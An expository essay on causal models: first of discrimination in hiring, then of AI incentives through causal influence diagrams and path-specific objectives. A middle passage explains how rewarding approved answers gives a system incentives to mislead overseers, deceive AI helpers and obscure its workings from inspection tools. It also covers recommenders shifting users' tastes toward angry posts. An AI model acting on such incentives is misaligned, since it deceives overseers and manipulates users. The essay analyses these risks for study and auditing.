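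Calculating that direct effect requires modularity, the assumption that one causal link can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Mass and believing in the Resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, so if a graph treated them as effects of being Catholic and held both fixed, it isn't clear what would be left to have a direct effect. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics gave it up, the category would change. They think that sex also consists partly of social facts, such as the association of mathematics with men. If they are right, the choice of department is not a separate variable that sex causes. In the hiring case, dividing 3.5 points into 2 and 1.5 would make little sense if shorter careers are part of what it means to be a woman in that labour market.

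Some researchers reply by choosing a different variable, such as an employer's perception of race or a signal of it. A name on a CV is one such signal, and it is easy to change. In one experiment, researchers assigned names to CVs at random, and the CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews than those with Black-sounding names.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, want to keep race itself as a cause. They use the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. "Red" and "crimson" can't be separate variables in one graph, because turning a red object blue also changes its shade. But each can have its own graph, with a rule that matches shades to colours. They treat race the same way, as a summary of lower-level facts such as ancestry, appearance and social position. Changing someone's race in the model means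 changing enough of those facts to change the summary.

This works only if the different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect on the outcome. An employer who reacted strongly to names but not at all to neighbourhoods would violate that condition. Mossé and colleagues also accept that someone has to judge which facts make up race, but their method makes that judgement explicit so that others can dispute it.

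In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) rejects the assumption that measuring an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. A study of prosecutors could compare Black and white suspects arrested in the same neighbourhood, or in neighbourhoods typical of each group. The two comparisons measure different effects of race. In the hiring case, the effect is 2 points when the men and women compared have equal experience, and 3.5 points when they have the experience typical of their group.

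The choice of what to hold fixed can change a finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates and found no clear preference when the candidates' other traits were equal, but a preference for Hispanic candidates when those traits varied with ethnicity as they typically do. Auditors who report a single figure for discrimination should therefore state what they held fixed and why.

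### Diagrams that include goals

Causal influence diagrams extend causal graphs to systems that pursue goals. Circles represent ordinary variables, rectangles represent decisions and diamonds represent goals. Arrows into a decision show what the system knows when it decides. Ordinary variables follow fixed equations, while the system chooses the decision rule that maximizes the goal's expected value.

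Ward, Everitt and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, use these diagrams to find "instrumental control incentives", which are reasons to influence a variable as a means to the goal. For a single decision, the diagram permits an incentive to control a variable X only if it contains a directed path of the form

decision → … → X → … → goal

An auditor can check for such paths before anyone trains the system, because the test uses only the diagram's arrows. If the diagram is right and contains no such path, there is no incentive. A path makes an incentive possible, but whether one exists depends on the numbers.

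Suppose a recommender whose goal is clicks must choose whether to show a user varied posts or angry ones for two months. The user slightly prefers varied posts at first but would develop a taste for angry ones.

| Choice | Clicks in first month | Clicks in second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied posts | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Angry posts | 250 | 450 | 700 |

The diagram has a path from the choice of posts through the user's tastes to clicks. The system does have an incentive to change those tastes here, because doing so gains it 100 clicks. Ward and colleagues consider it unclear whether current recommenders manipulate people.

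When human overseers reward a system for answers they approve of, a path runs from the answer through their beliefs to the reward, so by the same test the diagram permits an incentive to mislead them. Giving the overseers an AI helper that points out errors may make them harder to mislead, but the path remains, and the system now has an incentive to deceive the helper as well. Tools that inspect the system's internal workings create an incentive to obscure those workings. An agent rewarded whenever an engineer approves its causal graph would likewise have an incentive to mislead the engineer, since a persuasive graph would earn the same reward as a correct one.

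### Removing a path from the objective

One way to protect users' tastes is to penalise the recommender for changing them. The penalty compares a user's tastes with what they would have been under a harmless baseline, such as showing the user varied posts. Ward and colleagues point out that this gives the system an incentive to keep tastes at the baseline, so it might try to stop a user from developing new interests.

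A path-specific objective instead trains the system as if its choice had no effect on tastes. The system maximises

clicks(choice, tastes under the baseline)

This calculation has the same form as Y(1, M(0)) in the hiring case, with tastes in place of experience. It keeps the user's tastes as they would be after varied posts, so angry posts now count for 250 clicks in each month, or 500 in total. Varied posts still count for 600, so the system chooses them. Holtman's planning world also contains a deliberate error, which protects a stop button.

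The system no longer gains by changing the user's tastes, but it loses nothing by changing them either. If angry posts got 320 clicks in the first month, they would count for 640, so the system would choose them and shift the user's tastes as a side effect. Ward and colleagues accept that path-specific objectives therefore don't prevent echo chambers.

The method also protects only the variables included in the diagram. Suppose angry posts make checking the site a habit, which adds another 150 clicks in the second month, but the diagram omits habits. The objective counts those clicks as a direct result of the posts, so angry posts count for 250 + 250 + 150 = 650 and again score higher than varied posts. An auditor who looked only at the diagram would find no path left to remove.

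Even a diagram that includes every path can give the wrong result if the strengths of its arrows are wrong. A hidden cause of both tastes and clicks would distort the division between the path the objective removes and the one it keeps, as the industry contact did in the hiring audit. Developers also need a model of how posts change tastes to calculate the objective. Ward and colleagues cite work that inferred such a model from users' interactions with a recommender, but only in a toy environment.

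### Decisions that repeat and systems that join

The path test covers one decision, but real recommenders make many and exchange data with other systems. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes how to build diagrams for such cases from smaller components. Each component has decisions, goals and equations, plus some "root" variables whose values come from outside. Two components join at shared variables, called a bridge. A structural causal decision process repeats a component each period, passes some variables on to the next period, and usually gives later rewards less weight.

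The simplest example is a person who decides how much to spend this year and how much to save for next year. Savings are the bridge between the two years, because nothing else about this year affects the next. But if people who spend a lot become harder to satisfy, this year's spending also affects next year's satisfaction, so it has to be part of the bridge.

When the bridge satisfies a certain independence condition, an analyst can solve the later component first and use the result to solve the earlier one. With 100 possible decision rules in each component and 10 possible values for the bridge, this takes about 100 × 10 + 100 = 1,100 evaluations instead of 100 × 100 = 10,000. The components can also describe agents that forget information or give something up to remember it, which standard models of repeated decisions generally leave out.

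Joining components can create an incentive that neither had alone. Suppose a recommender's goal is this month's clicks. Its posts change the user's tastes for next month, but nothing in the one-month diagram depends on those later tastes, so the recommender passes the path test. Once the process repeats, next month's tastes affect next month's clicks, which completes a path from this month's posts through the user's tastes to later clicks. If the system gives the second month a weight of w, angry posts score 250 + 450w and varied posts score 300 + 300w, so angry posts score higher whenever w is above one third.

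Benthall and Lujan give conditions for solving joined models efficiently, but they don't give a test for incentives in those models, and they leave models with several agents to future work. For now, an auditor could solve the joined model twice, once unchanged and once with tastes fixed at the baseline, and check whether the system's decisions change.
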